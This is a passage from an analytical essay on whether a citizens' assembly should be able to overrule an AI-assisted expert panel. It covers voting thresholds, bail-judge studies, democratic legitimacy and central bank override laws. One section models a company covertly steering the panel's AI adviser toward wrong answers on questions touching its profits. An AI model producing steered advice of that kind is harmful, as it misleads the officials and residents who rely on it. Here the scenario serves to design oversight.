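If overruling requires 58 votes, the assembly overrules the panel only 252 times and is right in 69% of those cases. Overall accuracy rises by about one percentage point. A two-thirds requirement, common in constitutions, would be nearly useless here because members who are right 55% of the time hardly ever produce 68 correct votes.

The gain depends on how accurate the panel is. If the panel were right 90% of the time, 56 assembly votes would be enough to overrule it, and the assembly would raise accuracy to 93%. If the panel were right 99% of the time, overruling it would take 62 votes and would improve only about 5 decisions in 10,000. The assembly therefore helps less as AI-assisted panels become more accurate, unless the panels' errors become more harmful or someone begins to cause them deliberately.

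A vote also discards information, because a member who is nearly certain counts the same as one who is guessing. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the weighting rule to other inputs, such as how strongly each person believes an answer. The assembly could ask members how confident they are, but this would help only if the more confident members were right more often.

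### When someone steers the adviser

The 95% figure assumes an honest adviser. If someone steers the adviser to the wrong answer on a share s of questions, the panel always follows the adviser, and the assembly is unaffected, then the panel's accuracy is 95% × (1 − s). This is lower than the assembly's 84% when s exceeds about 11%, and the region would then do better to let a bare majority overrule the panel than to let nobody overrule it.

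| Share of questions steered | Nobody overrules | 51 votes overrule | 58 votes overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 84.4% | 92.9% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 76.0% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 84.4% | 77.7% |

When steering affects more than 11% of questions, a bare majority is not necessarily the best rule. At 20%, the panel's recommendation is weaker evidence than before, so 54 votes are enough to outweigh it, and a rule with that threshold would be right 88% of the time. A bare majority becomes the best rule only when the panel is less accurate than a single citizen, which requires steering on more than 42% of questions.

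These figures apply if the company is equally likely to steer the answer to any question, but it has little reason to distort answers that don't affect its profits. Suppose it has an interest in one question in ten, such as whether to enlarge hospitals that buy its equipment, and it steers half of those. That is 5% of all questions, too few to justify overruling by bare majority in general. But on the questions where the company has an interest, the panel is right less than half the time. If the region lets a bare majority overrule on those questions and requires 58 votes on the rest, it will be right about 95% of the time, compared with 93% if it requires 58 votes throughout. Knowing which questions affect the company's profits could therefore improve decisions more than a better estimate of the panel's average accuracy.

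These results hold only if the members form their views without the steered system's influence. If its arguments reach them through witnesses and lower each member's accuracy on steered questions to 49%, the share of questions that must be steered before letting a bare majority overrule the system improves decisions rises from 11% to about 20%.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Closing good departments may be a more serious error than keeping bad ones, though the two have so far counted equally. If a ministry closes departments and later finds that it was wrong, the nurses will already have left, whereas if it wrongly waits, it can usually close the departments the next year.

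For every 10,000 recommendations to close, an assembly that could only block, and could do so by a bare majority, would stop 422 bad closures and 1,485 good ones. Blocking therefore reduces total harm when a mistaken closure is more than about 3.5 times (1,485/422) as harmful as a mistaken delay. If a mistaken closure does ten units of harm and a mistaken delay does one, the assembly prevents 4,220 units of harm and causes 1,485, even though 78% of its blocks are mistaken.

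As with steering, a bare majority improves on no veto well before it becomes the best rule. At a cost ratio of 3.5, the best threshold is 55 votes, and it doesn't fall to 51 until the ratio reaches about 16. Conversely, Shapley and Grofman note that people who are reluctant to amend a constitution should require a special majority for amendments. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush show how the best rule depends on the decision-maker's preferences as well as the advisers' competence. It may be a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a qualified majority.

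The ratio can also be reversed. If patients are dying in understaffed departments, a year's delay may be the worse mistake, and a veto by bare majority would then do serious harm. The ratio is partly a value judgment, so the panel cannot get it from its model. Whoever sets it should do so before the vote, because both sides will be tempted to choose a figure that suits them once they know the result.

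### If members judge worse or share their errors

The assumption that members are right 55% of the time and err independently is favourable. The next table shows how the results change without it. The panel is still right 95% of the time, except where steering lowers its accuracy, and its errors remain independent of the assembly's.

| Assumption about the members | Accuracy when a bare majority overrules | Votes that outweigh the panel | Steering above which a bare majority helps | Cost ratio above which a bare-majority veto pays |
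|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 55% of the time, independent | 84% | 58 | 11% | 3.5 |
| Right 51% of the time, independent | 58% | 88 | 39% | 14 |
| Right 55% of the time, errors correlated at 0.1 | About 62% | None | 35% | 12 |
| Shared evidence misleads them one time in five | 80% | None | 16% | 4.8 |

An assembly whose members are right 51% of the time would almost never produce 88 votes against a mistaken panel, so accuracy alone would not justify letting it overrule. It would be worse for the region to overestimate its citizens and keep the threshold at 58 votes, because accuracy would then fall from 95% to about 90%. A legislature that doesn't know how well members judge should therefore err toward a high threshold, which loses at most the small gain from overruling.

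With a correlation of 0.1, all 101 votes together carry roughly as much information as nine independent votes. The panel counts for nearly 15 independent votes, so even a unanimous assembly does not clearly outweigh it.

The last row uses the earlier example of shared evidence. Members are right 59% of the time on average, which is better than in the first row, but a lopsided vote now shows only which way the briefing pointed, and the briefing is wrong one time in five. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a bloc of correlated voters as a single voter. The whole assembly then multiplies the odds by at most 4, compared with the panel's 19. If the region ignored this and let 58 votes overrule the panel, accuracy would drop from 95% to 81%.

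A larger majority is sometimes more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. Real assemblies are unlikely to be this extreme, but an organiser who sees 95 votes out of 101 on a hard question should check whether a single speaker or document produced that majority.

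Errors that the assembly shares with the panel reduce the benefit of a supermajority, though they leave the 84% figure unchanged because it depends only on the assembly's own accuracy. Suppose the questions the panel gets wrong are also harder for citizens, so that each member is right only half the time on them and 55% of the time on the rest. Requiring 58 votes would then produce an accuracy of 94.6%, slightly worse than leaving the panel alone. To break even, members would have to be right about 52% of the time on the questions the panel gets wrong.

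The assembly's disagreement can help identify questions that need a second study, even when its answer is not useful. If a second panel studied every question on which the assembly disagreed with the first panel, and was also right 95% of the time with independent errors, the final accuracy would be about 98%. That is higher than any voting threshold would achieve, but 19% of questions would have to be studied twice. If the second panel relied on the same AI system as the first, it would tend to repeat the first panel's mistakes, and much of the gain would disappear.

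### Judges who overrode a risk score

The best evidence on how people use the power to overrule algorithms comes from courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based program scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could ignore the recommendation for any reason. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

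It is hard to tell whether the overrides were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show roughly how often everyone in that group would have misbehaved. The researchers extrapolated from these records to estimate the program's results at many cutoffs. They compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely more lenient would not appear less skilled.

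Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (15%). About 90% of the judges did worse than the program would have, and nearly 70% overrode no better than at random. The remaining 10% did better and seem to have used relevant facts that the program lacked, such as warning signs a court officer had noted. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

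A court that wanted to reserve the power to override for the best 10% of judges could not reliably identify them. The researchers could estimate how many there were, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. Kogelmann's problem of finding the competent remains even where a court has hundreds of decisions per judge and a legal definition of success.

### What happens when people have the last word

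*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were the better judges, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

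In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time, so following it improved their accuracy, but most of their decisions to overrule it must have been wrong. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

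That is discouraging for an assembly less accurate than the panel, because its members need to know when they are right and may lack the knowledge to tell. Explanations of the AI's answers and statements of its confidence made no significant difference on average. The finding is also relevant to the panel, which combines people and AI. If panel members override a better system on instinct, the ministry may be comparing the assembly with a panel that is less accurate than its software.

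These experiments used AI systems that newer models have surpassed, and their results varied widely. They do not show how people would use today's systems. But as AI improves, human intervention reduces accuracy on more tasks, unless people also get better at choosing when to intervene.

### More recent evidence

Overriding can also protect people from a poor tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of about 1,900 cases, judges saw recommendations from a risk assessment that combines nine factors. Judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of cases when they did not see them, and in about 25% when they did. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judges more accurate. But following the tool alone would have led to worse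 decisions than the judges made, mainly because it would have meant imposing cash bail on many people who would not have reoffended.

The two bail studies used different tools and outcome measures, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges overrode a program that ranked defendants better than they did, while judges in Dane County resisted one that was too harsh. The comparison fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that the relative accuracy of the person and the machine matters a great deal. A ministry therefore needs to test its own panel before deciding how freely an assembly may overrule the panel.

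Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from this literature that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find little sign that judges rely on them too much, and in one study the algorithm's influence declined over time. They also warn against trusting laboratory comparisons of algorithms with laypeople. Participants usually receive a short list of relevant facts, and in one well-known study they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Judges have to pick out what matters from police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court. An assembly that hears witnesses for several weekends has a task closer to the judges'.

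University advising offers a more hopeful example. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a Georgia State University programme in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help them. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the software did not have, such as a student's money problems or career plans. Their test is necessary but not sufficient to establish expert judgment, so the true share may be lower. The programme raised graduation rates by 7%, but Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions where it had a significant positive effect. The advisers learned about students' circumstances by talking to them regularly, much as an assembly might learn about a flooded valley road by questioning villagers.

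### From single professionals to an assembly

None of these studies tested a deliberating group that could overrule a better-informed panel. They measured individuals, most of whom worked alone and quickly. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. An assembly has far more time, and a vote among many people cancels some of the random variation in their judgments.

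But a vote does not cancel shared errors, such as giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, and adding more judges would not help if their overrides were no better than random. The results for individuals are therefore a better guide to an assembly's biases than to its overall accuracy.

An assembly's vote also has a margin, so a decision by 58 to 43 can be distinguished from one by 51 to 50. A single judge's override doesn't show whether she was certain or nearly indifferent. The supermajority rule relies on the margin, but deliberation can make it less informative if hesitant members join the larger side. The organisers could hold a secret ballot after the witnesses have spoken but before the final discussion, and be somewhat suspicious if the margin is much larger when members vote again afterwards.

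Judges and assemblies usually see the recommendation before they decide. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice can probably point to that advice if the release turns out badly.

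Accountability to voters did not make judges use algorithms better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, with little change in misconduct. This weakens Landa and Pevnick's case for giving the final decision to someone who can lose office, at least where voters notice one kind of mistake more than another. Members of an assembly may feel this pressure less because they vote anonymously and never stand for re-election.

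The assembly's greatest disadvantage compared with the judges in the mid-Atlantic study is its lack of practice. The judges handled about 600 cases each on average, while an assembly may decide only one. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people judge their own accuracy and an AI's better when they learn the correct answer after each case. The ministry could give members fifty past forecasts from the panel, ask them which to reject, and then reveal what happened. This would teach members something about when to trust the panel. It would also give the ministry an estimate of q, the share of overrulings that are right, before it had to set the number of votes needed to overrule.

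## How much decision quality legitimacy can outweigh

A ministry that ran this test might find that the assembly's interventions make hospital decisions slightly worse on average. Brennan would count that as a reason to take the power away. Theorists who value equal power would want the region to keep it and accept the worse decisions. The two sides disagree about how much decision quality a society may give up so that the right people decide.

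Legitimacy is moral permissibility, so an illegitimate exercise of power is impermissible even if it leads to good decisions. Decision quality competes with procedural legitimacy, which here means everyone's claim to an equal say in the decisions that bind them. Together, these two values determine what a government may do, but philosophers combine them differently.

### Three ways of combining the two values

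On the strictest view, no gain in decision quality can override a lack of procedural legitimacy. If the panel has no right to impose its plan, it may not do so, however many lives the plan would save. On a second view, the body with the better procedural claim decides as long as its decisions are good enough. On a third view, procedural legitimacy and decision quality each have a weight, and a large enough loss of quality outweighs the value of an equal say.

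Two hypothetical decisions show where these views differ. In the first, the panel is right about hospital closures 95% of the time, and a well-briefed assembly is right 90% of the time. A mistake in either direction causes about 20 deaths before a later government corrects it. Letting the assembly decide therefore causes, on average, one more death than letting the panel decide (5% × 20).

The second decision is about a dam above a valley where 2,000 people live. The wall has begun to move, and it has a one in ten chance of failing this winter and killing everyone below. The panel wants to drain the reservoir, which would ruin the farmers' next harvest, but the assembly votes to wait. On questions like this, the panel is still right 95% of the time and the assembly 60%, whether or not the danger is real. The panel would miss a real danger 5% of the time, which gives 10 expected deaths (0.1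 × 0.05 × 2,000). The assembly would miss it 40% of the time, which gives 80.

The table assumes that "good enough" means right at least 75% of the time, and that the region would give up as many as five expected lives to keep a decision in citizens' hands. Both figures are arbitrary.

| | Emergency departments | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of panel and assembly | 95% and 90% | 95% and 60% |
| Extra expected deaths if the assembly decides | 1 | 70 |
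| Who decides if no gain in quality can override legitimacy | Assembly | Assembly |
| Who decides if adequate quality is enough | Assembly | Panel |
| Who decides if the two values trade off | Assembly | Panel |

The strict view looks worst in the case of the dam, though it would still let the panel publish its warning and help people leave. If 90% of the valley's residents left, the expected deaths from the assembly's decision would fall to 8, fewer than if the panel had decided and everyone had stayed. But some people cannot leave, and others will trust the vote and stay. A defender of the strict view has to accept that 101 strangers were entitled to take that risk with these people's lives.

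The other two views agree in the table but not in general. Under the second view, an assembly that was right 80% of the time about dams could decide, even though its decision would lead to 30 more expected deaths than the panel's. Under the third view, the panel would decide. An assembly might also be right only 60% of the time about which of two bus timetables would bring more patients to hospital. It would fail the second view's 75% standard, but it could still decide under the third view's trade-off because a bad timetable does so little harm. Most supporters of the second view would probably raise the standard when more is at stake, but their view would then be hard to tell apart from a trade-off.

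Better AI also affects the two views differently. If a mistaken hospital decision caused 60 deaths instead of 20, the assembly's lower accuracy would lead to 3 more expected deaths, which is within the region's limit. If the panel's accuracy then rose to 99.9%, the difference would grow to nearly 6 and the trade-off would favour the panel, even though the assembly judged as well as before. Under a fixed standard of adequacy, the assembly would keep its power however good the panel became. Anyone who wants citizens to keep the final say as AI improves therefore has a reason to prefer the fixed standard, or to give an equal say a very large weight.

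The answer then depends on how high the standard is. Epistemic proceduralism, Estlund's view in *Democratic Authority*, requires a democratic procedure to do better than chance. An assembly that is right about dams 60% of the time meets that standard, but 80 expected deaths is a lot to accept for such a modest achievement.

### Symmetrical subjection and the competence gap

In the conference draft *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) considers how strong a requirement of democracy could be if some undemocratic arrangement would produce far better and more just decisions. He assumes for the sake of argument that such arrangements exist, and he doubts that many theorists would insist on democracy no matter how much worse or less just its decisions were.

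He first denies that democracy frees people from the power of others, because an outvoted citizen must obey laws that others chose. Democracy is distinctive for its *symmetrical subjection*, meaning that nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. If people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, that could explain why a majority may pass laws that a council of the wise may not.

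Symmetrical subjection differs from equal influence over results. Residents who vote on street names influence the names but have hardly any power over one another, whereas a vote on speed limits gives them power over everyone who drives. People can also have equal influence without being equally subject to the laws. Officials from a colonising state, for example, might each have one vote in the colony, like everyone else, but be exempt from its laws. The staff of a foreign AI developer are in a somewhat similar position, since they may shape the region's hospital plan without living under it.

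Estlund then compares epistocracy with paternalism, which he defines broadly as interfering with people's choices to prevent practical or moral mistakes. Adults generally have a right to make their own choices even if someone else would choose better, but a parent may stop a four-year-old from running across a road. Estlund calls this exception a *competence gap*. It requires that the person's judgment fall below some threshold and that the interference prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Being more competent than someone is not enough to justify interfering, so a brilliant investor may not take over the savings of a merely competent one.

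If the right to run one's own life has this limit, the right to an equal share in political power might have it too. The voting age already sets one such limit, so democrats have to explain why the conventional threshold is justified but a much higher one is not.

Estlund argues that the right to vote is less secure than the right to run one's own life, because people have a much weaker claim to make mistakes with other people's lives than with their own. A patient who refuses an operation mainly risks her own health, but a voter helps decide what happens to everyone else.

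Estlund also identifies a possible reply for democrats. When an elected legislature bans a dangerous drug for people's own good, the law is paternalistic, but citizens are still symmetrically subject to one another. So the fact that paternalism is sometimes justified doesn't show that unequal rule ever is. The right against unequal rule might have fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism, though Estlund doesn't argue that it does.

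Estlund thinks many other defences of political equality, including his own, face the same challenge. His qualified acceptability requirement gives weight to points of view that may be mistaken, so he has to explain why satisfying them is worth forgoing better and more just laws. John Rawls gave equal basic liberties strict priority over other benefits, so a Rawlsian has to explain why political equality must not give way to more just decisions. Estlund thinks defenders of democracy could argue that equality matters more than better decisions, that democratic decisions are good enough to make epistocracy's advantage modest, or both. He doubts that the appeal to equality will succeed without some defence of the quality of democratic decisions.

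Estlund presents the competence gap as a challenge that democrats must answer, and expressly denies suggesting that they can't. He doesn't endorse epistocracy, but he ends with the thought that some injustices may be justified if they prevent worse ones. In that case, epistocracy could in principle be morally preferable, though he says this would need much more thought.

The two-part exception would leave the decision about emergency departments to the assembly. The assembly is right 90% of the time, which is above any sensible threshold, so the exception would not apply however much better the panel became. The dam decision could satisfy both parts, but the comparison with children is weaker than it looks in that case. The assembly might become competent by listening to an engineer for an afternoon, which a four-year-old could not. If there is time, the region should first give members better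 evidence. The case for taking the decision away from them becomes serious only if they still judge badly with it.

### When an AI's values coerce people

The weight of an equal say may also depend on whether people are being coerced. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum consider whether the people who choose an AI system's values coerce the people who use it. They think coercion is usually a more pressing worry than authority, because a system that refuses a request does not command anyone to do anything. For example, passengers in a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed can't go faster, but no one has ordered them to travel slowly.

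If such a limit is coercive, the coercer is whoever chose it. An abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling her bank account, and a company might coerce her by controlling what her AI will do. Whether the company does coerce her depends on her alternatives. If an assistant refuses to order meat, that doesn't coerce anyone who can easily buy it herself or switch to another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce anyone who can shop elsewhere. The refusal would be coercive if that assistant became the only practical way to shop.

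An argument for democratic control on these grounds needs four claims: that an AI's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts have no other way of preventing it. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each. The second claim assumes that coercion is wrong, although the argument begins from deep uncertainty about what is right. The third is difficult because every vote needs rules, and if some people can reasonably reject the rules, it is unclear how the result can justify anything to them. The principles that everyone could accept might also be too thin to govern a real system, and whoever filled in the rest would be imposing values again. The fourth is doubtful because experts could prevent coercion by making sure people always have several systems with different values to choose from.

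Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgment and public participation may work best for at least some uses, with safeguards against monopolies and systems that are too alike. The last safeguard matters because users gain little from choosing between brands that all refuse the same requests.

In the hospital case, the panel's AI coerces nobody as long as the panel is free to reject its advice. Coercion begins when the ministry acts. Competition between AI developers may protect a villager as a customer, because she can switch to another chatbot, but she can't escape the ministry's decision by switching to another emergency department if the nearest one is an hour away. She therefore has a much stronger claim to a say in that decision than in the design of a medical chatbot she can ignore.

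### Acceptance among the losing side

Even a legitimate decision can fail if the losers refuse to cooperate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance and argues that good performance does not guarantee it. Social media companies made it far easier for people to speak and organise, yet the public increasingly questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri recommends that rules for AI come from institutions people already recognise, take a familiar form, and be open to challenge.

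*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they had opposed, a form of acceptance that political scientists call *losers' consent*. In the study, 181 online workers in the United States were asked to vote on three proposals: a $30 hourly minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants.

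The experiment combined two treatments to form four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half the participants first gave an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and political views. About half of those interviewed, and about half of the rest, saw a display that arranged other participants by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw it could read excerpts from these people's interviews and hear their recorded voices, and the researchers steered them to at least one supporter, one opponent and one person in between. Then every participant learned that the decision had gone against them.

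Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised understanding of the decision by 0.77 standard deviations and trust in it by 0.71. It also raised willingness to comply by 0.34 and the feeling of having been heard by 0.29, but the evidence for these two effects is weaker. Trust rose even though the display did not measurably change support for the proposals.

The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who were interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. They separately recruited the people who weren't interviewed, so this comparison is less secure than the one between people who did and didn't see the display. If the finding holds up, a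 ministry that interviews thousands of villagers and then closes their departments anyway could make them angrier than if it had not interviewed them.

The decisions were simulated, and the researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that average support would match a defeat. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing their own recording among the others, all of them genuine, reassured them. Fixing the result in advance was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, but if a ministry did the same with a real plan to close a hospital, the villagers' trust would not make the closure legitimate.

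The study also asked people about imaginary decisions and did not test whether they obeyed real ones. In follow-up interviews, participants wanted to know who had voted which way and why. One complained that "the majority supported it" was no reason, because nobody had explained whether the proposal would be good for business. Better explanations might win acceptance for a closure, but they would not give the villagers any power over it.

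Acceptance can affect the quality of a decision, for example when nurses stay in their jobs because they had a say in the decision. Widespread refusal to accept a decision may also help a government notice something unfair in how it was made. But a panel that was steered could win more trust than an honest one by explaining itself better, so acceptance is poor evidence of legitimacy.

### Laws that let governments overrule central banks

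Some democracies already let elected politicians overrule a better-informed expert body. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia let their central banks set interest rates, partly because a government facing an election may be tempted to cut rates to create a short boom, even though inflation would follow. But all three governments kept a legal power to overrule the bank.

Under the Bank of England Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the British Treasury may by order give the bank directions on monetary policy, after consulting its governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even with their approval, it ends after three months. While it is in force, the bank's usual legal objectives have no effect. According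 to the Bank of England's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, these are to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy.

No British government seems to have used the power. In a ministerial answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Lord Barnett* (2014), the minister said it had not been used since the bank gained independence over interest rates in 1997, even during the financial crisis. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) reports that the Treasury had still not used any of its powers to direct the bank.

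Canada's finance minister can overrule the central bank without an emergency. Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the minister and the bank's governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree about monetary policy, the minister may, with the cabinet's formal approval, issue a written directive that the bank must obey. The directive must be specific and apply for a stated period. The government must publish it immediately and present it to Parliament within fifteen days, or within fifteen sitting days if Parliament is away, but Parliament does not have to approve it.

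In *Central Bank Independence*, Daly uses the consultation rule to defend a Canadian finance minister who was criticized for a remark about monetary policy. Since the law requires the minister and the governor to discuss monetary policy, Daly thinks the minister may well have made the remark with the governor's approval. Evidence on how often governments use such powers is firmer for Britain and Australia, so Canada is more useful as an example of how to design them.

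Australia recently debated whether the government should keep its power to override the Reserve Bank. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* notes that the government formally recognised the bank's independence in 1996, when the Reserve Bank Act already contained this power. An independent review later recommended repealing it. According to AAP's *Door opens for long delayed Reserve Bank reforms* (2024), the reviewers argued that no government had ever used the power and that removing it would strengthen the bank's independence. The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* reports that they also claimed keeping it would undermine the bank's credibility.

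The government first agreed to abolish the power. Grudnoff (2024), in *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)*, called this an error because control of monetary policy is so important. Several former governors of the bank also wanted to keep the power. One of them, Bernie Fraser, called it a "safety valve" and warned that scrapping it might lead politicians to restrict the bank's independence in other ways.

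The defenders of the override won. The part on independence in the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) repeals only the first subsection of the section containing the override, and it adds a new duty to keep the government informed. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the power survived despite the review. During the negotiations, the Greens wanted the government to use the power to force an interest rate cut, but the government did not agree. The episode supports both sides, since a reserve power does tempt politicians to demand popular decisions from experts, although this government resisted the temptation.

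### A power held in reserve

Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow legal override may protect a central bank better than having none. American law gives the Treasury no comparable power over monetary policy, but presidents have still put informal pressure on the Federal Reserve. In November 2018, for example, Donald Trump hinted that he might dismiss its chair, and experts were unsure whether the law allowed it. A British government that wanted lower rates could lawfully override the Bank of England, but only by acting openly and persuading both Houses of Parliament. A comparison of two countries cannot show that the legal power causes the restraint. Salib is also a lawyer at the Bank, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Still, they seem right that the law should define the circumstances for an override narrowly and in advance, and that the government should act openly and answer to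 the legislature.

It is hard to know why a power to overrule experts goes unused. The experts may have decided well, or governments may have feared a political backlash if they intervened. The experts may also have quietly adjusted their decisions to avoid a clash, in which case the power has an effect that can't be measured by counting how often it is used. The hospital panel might likewise drop a sound plan because it expects the assembly to reject it. This would be easier to detect if the panel published its first recommendation before consulting anyone about what the assembly would accept.

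The comparison with an assembly has limits. A finance minister has economists to advise her and must answer to voters, while an assembly has no such advice or accountability unless a legislature provides for it. Politicians' powers over central banks may also need stricter conditions than an assembly with only a veto would, because they let politicians substitute their own policy.

Even so, a reserve power greatly reduces the conflict between the two values. Viehoff's account of equality requires that residents be able to take control of a decision that matters to them, not that they often do so. The loss in decision quality depends on how often they intervene. On the earlier figures, an assembly that overruled the panel at every disagreement would lower accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points. If it intervened in only one decision in a hundred, and was right in 22% of those cases, the loss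 would be about 0.6 points.

Rare use is less reassuring when one mistake could be catastrophic. Leaving the dam to the assembly would lose as many expected lives as leaving it 70 hospital decisions. An elected legislature could borrow from the British rule, under which an order takes effect immediately but lapses unless someone confirms it. It could authorise the panel to start draining the reservoir at once, but require it to stop after seven days unless the assembly agreed. Draining the reservoir unnecessarily would waste some water, but a mistaken delay could kill 2,000 people. Because the legislature would have granted this power in advance, even someone who thinks that no gain in quality can override procedural legitimacy could accept it.

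If the assembly voted after seven days to stop draining the reservoir, the three views would conflict again, though the partly drained reservoir would be less dangerous. The assembly should vote before the ministry closes the emergency departments, even for a trial period, because many of the nurses would probably leave before a later vote.
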